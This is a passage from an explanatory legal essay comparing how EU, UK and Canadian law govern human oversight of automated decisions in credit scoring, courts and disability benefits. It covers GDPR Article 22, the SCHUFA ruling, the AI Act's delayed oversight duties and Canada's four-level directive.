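Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is contract or consent, the person keeps "the right to obtain human intervention" and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

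Green warns that the word "solely" could make the article easy to avoid. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this by advising that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, she would have had no effective remedy, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to explain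 it.

The court did not set a threshold for "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. But the lender might have refused many of those people anyway. A better measure is how often the machine changes the human's mind. If officials would match the machine's answer in a share a₀ of cases without seeing it, and match it in a share a₁ after seeing it, then the share of disagreements that the machine removes is roughly

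(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

This assumes that seeing the answer never pushes an official away from it. For the judge in the Dane County trial, the result is (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.30, or about 17%, which hardly counts as drawing strongly. To take an invented example, if case managers would agree with a machine 90% of the time on their own and 99% of the time after seeing its draft, they give way in nine out of ten cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Courts have not adopted this test, and only the agency could run the experiment it needs.

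It is also unclear how far *SCHUFA* reaches, since the score and the refusal came from two businesses. A benefits department that both ran the software and employed the official who approved its drafts would hold all the information, so the woman's particular difficulty would not arise, but the court's broader concern about leaving people without protection would still apply.

A breach of Article 22 can lead to compensation and to fines of up to €20 million or, if higher, 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can face these fines.

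The UK has loosened its version of these rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make important decisions by machine if they tell the person, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Companies benefit most from the change. It makes little difference to Reid because stricter conditions still apply to health data. A department would need her explicit consent or, more realistically, legal authority and a substantial public interest. The *Social Security Act*'s provision for decisions by computer probably provides that authority.

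The new Act is clearer than the GDPR about officials whose involvement is only token. A decision counts as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement to be meaningful or not. The government could therefore help define the standard its own benefits department has to meet.

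### Oversight built into the system

The EU's AI Act is meant to make oversight possible before anyone uses the software. It classifies systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities interpret the facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits. Similar tools for arbitration are also high-risk, but software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, is not.

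Article 14 mainly binds the company that builds the system, which must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements come close to meeting three of the conditions of a working check: information, authority and, if "support" includes time, the means to look closely. The Act does not require the overseer to be independent.

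The law also does not require someone to approve every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) says the law requires a human who can override the machine, not just one who is present. In some settings, one official with a stop button watching thousands of benefit decisions might be enough. The Act does usually require two people to separately confirm each match made by certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, but no such rule applies when a person's benefits or court case depends on a machine.

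Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy and so has an interest in the answer, points out that a regulator can see whether an official attended a course but not whether the official would catch an error. In an experiment Bauer cites, 40 clinicians read knee scans with and without AI, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using it. The clinicians were presumably competent and free to overrule the AI. Adding deliberate errors to an official's queue would directly test whether the official catches them, but the Act doesn't require this.

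For most systems in courts and benefit offices, the company that builds the system also checks that it complies with the law. National authorities can inspect it later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, though each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. Inspections may not interfere with judges who are deciding cases. This protects judicial independence, but it leaves nobody outside the courts to check whether judges really oversee their tools, and Banks finds that job too big for judges to do alone.

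None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include those used by courts and benefit offices, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

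The regulation did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. It was one part of a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company automate a contract decision even when a person could have made it. That part does not appear to have become law. Until late 2027, then, Article 22 and national law are the main protection for a European in Reid's position.

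The AI Act also regulates companies that test a high-risk system on real people before launching it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these companies generally need each person's informed consent, and that the system's decisions must be reversible. The Act eases some paperwork for small companies, but not their duties under Article 14.

### Canada's four levels

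Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, bases the required human involvement on how serious and how reversible a decision's effects are. A department answers a published questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels. Decisions may be fully automated at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels the "final decision must be made by a human". The directive also covers software that only produces an assessment for an official.

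Scaling the safeguards this way is sensible because it reserves officials' time for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The weakness is that the department rates its own system. The questionnaire is public, so outsiders can challenge the department's answers, but that depends on someone making the effort.

Canadian courts have so far paid little attention to what happens before an official signs a decision. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) describes *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which an officer at the Canadian embassy in Turkey refused a man a work permit after using software called Chinook. The man argued that the government should explain how Chinook had affected the decision. The Federal Court held that any use of AI was "irrelevant", partly because an officer had made the decision.

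Under that reasoning, almost any signature would be enough. The European court took nearly the opposite approach in *SCHUFA*, where it looked past the lender's decision to the score behind it. Falco, a lawyer, suggests claimants could argue that they had a "legitimate expectation" of human oversight. That doctrine can hold officials to a procedure they have led people to expect. No court had tested the argument when Falco wrote, but the directive's public promise of a human decision at the higher levels might make it easier to win.

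### One refusal in three countries

Suppose Reid lives in three countries in turn and claims a similar disability benefit in each. Her form and her medical report disagree about how far she can walk, and the software refuses her claim. Either nobody looks at the refusal, or an official approves it after 20 seconds without opening the report.

| | Nobody looks | An official approves in 20 seconds |
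|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably unlawful, because the conflicting evidence is a reason for an official to handle the case | Outside the rule on full automation, but may still count as automated under Article 22 |
| UK | Probably lawful if the department tells her and lets her get a person to look again | Probably counts as full automation, with the same safeguards |
| Canada | Breaks the directive if the system is at one of the two higher levels | Probably complies, since a human made the final decision |

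Of the three countries, the UK is the most permissive when no official looks at the case, but it gives an agency little reason to add a token official, because Reid's rights should be the same with or without one. Canada's written rule is stricter at the higher levels, but an official can satisfy it more easily by just clicking to approve. Germany requires someone to handle the difficult cases, but its own rule barely specifies how carefully they must do so, which leaves the European courts to decide how much an official may rely on the draft.

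Proving a breach would not necessarily get Reid any money. In the UK, her tribunal would decide whether she qualifies for the benefit, not whether the department used its software properly. If she can walk too far to qualify, she could complain to the data protection regulator or claim compensation, but the refusal would stand. Under German law, a decision likewise generally stands despite a procedural fault that clearly did not affect the result. In Canada, she might ask a court to send the claim back for a new decision, though after *Haghshenas* she would need to show more than that the official had used AI.

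She would also have to find out about the 20 seconds. The refusal letter would probably carry an official's name however long the official had spent on her file. The software's log would show when the official opened and approved the draft, and whether they opened the medical report. But the department keeps that log, and Reid would need a reason to ask for it.
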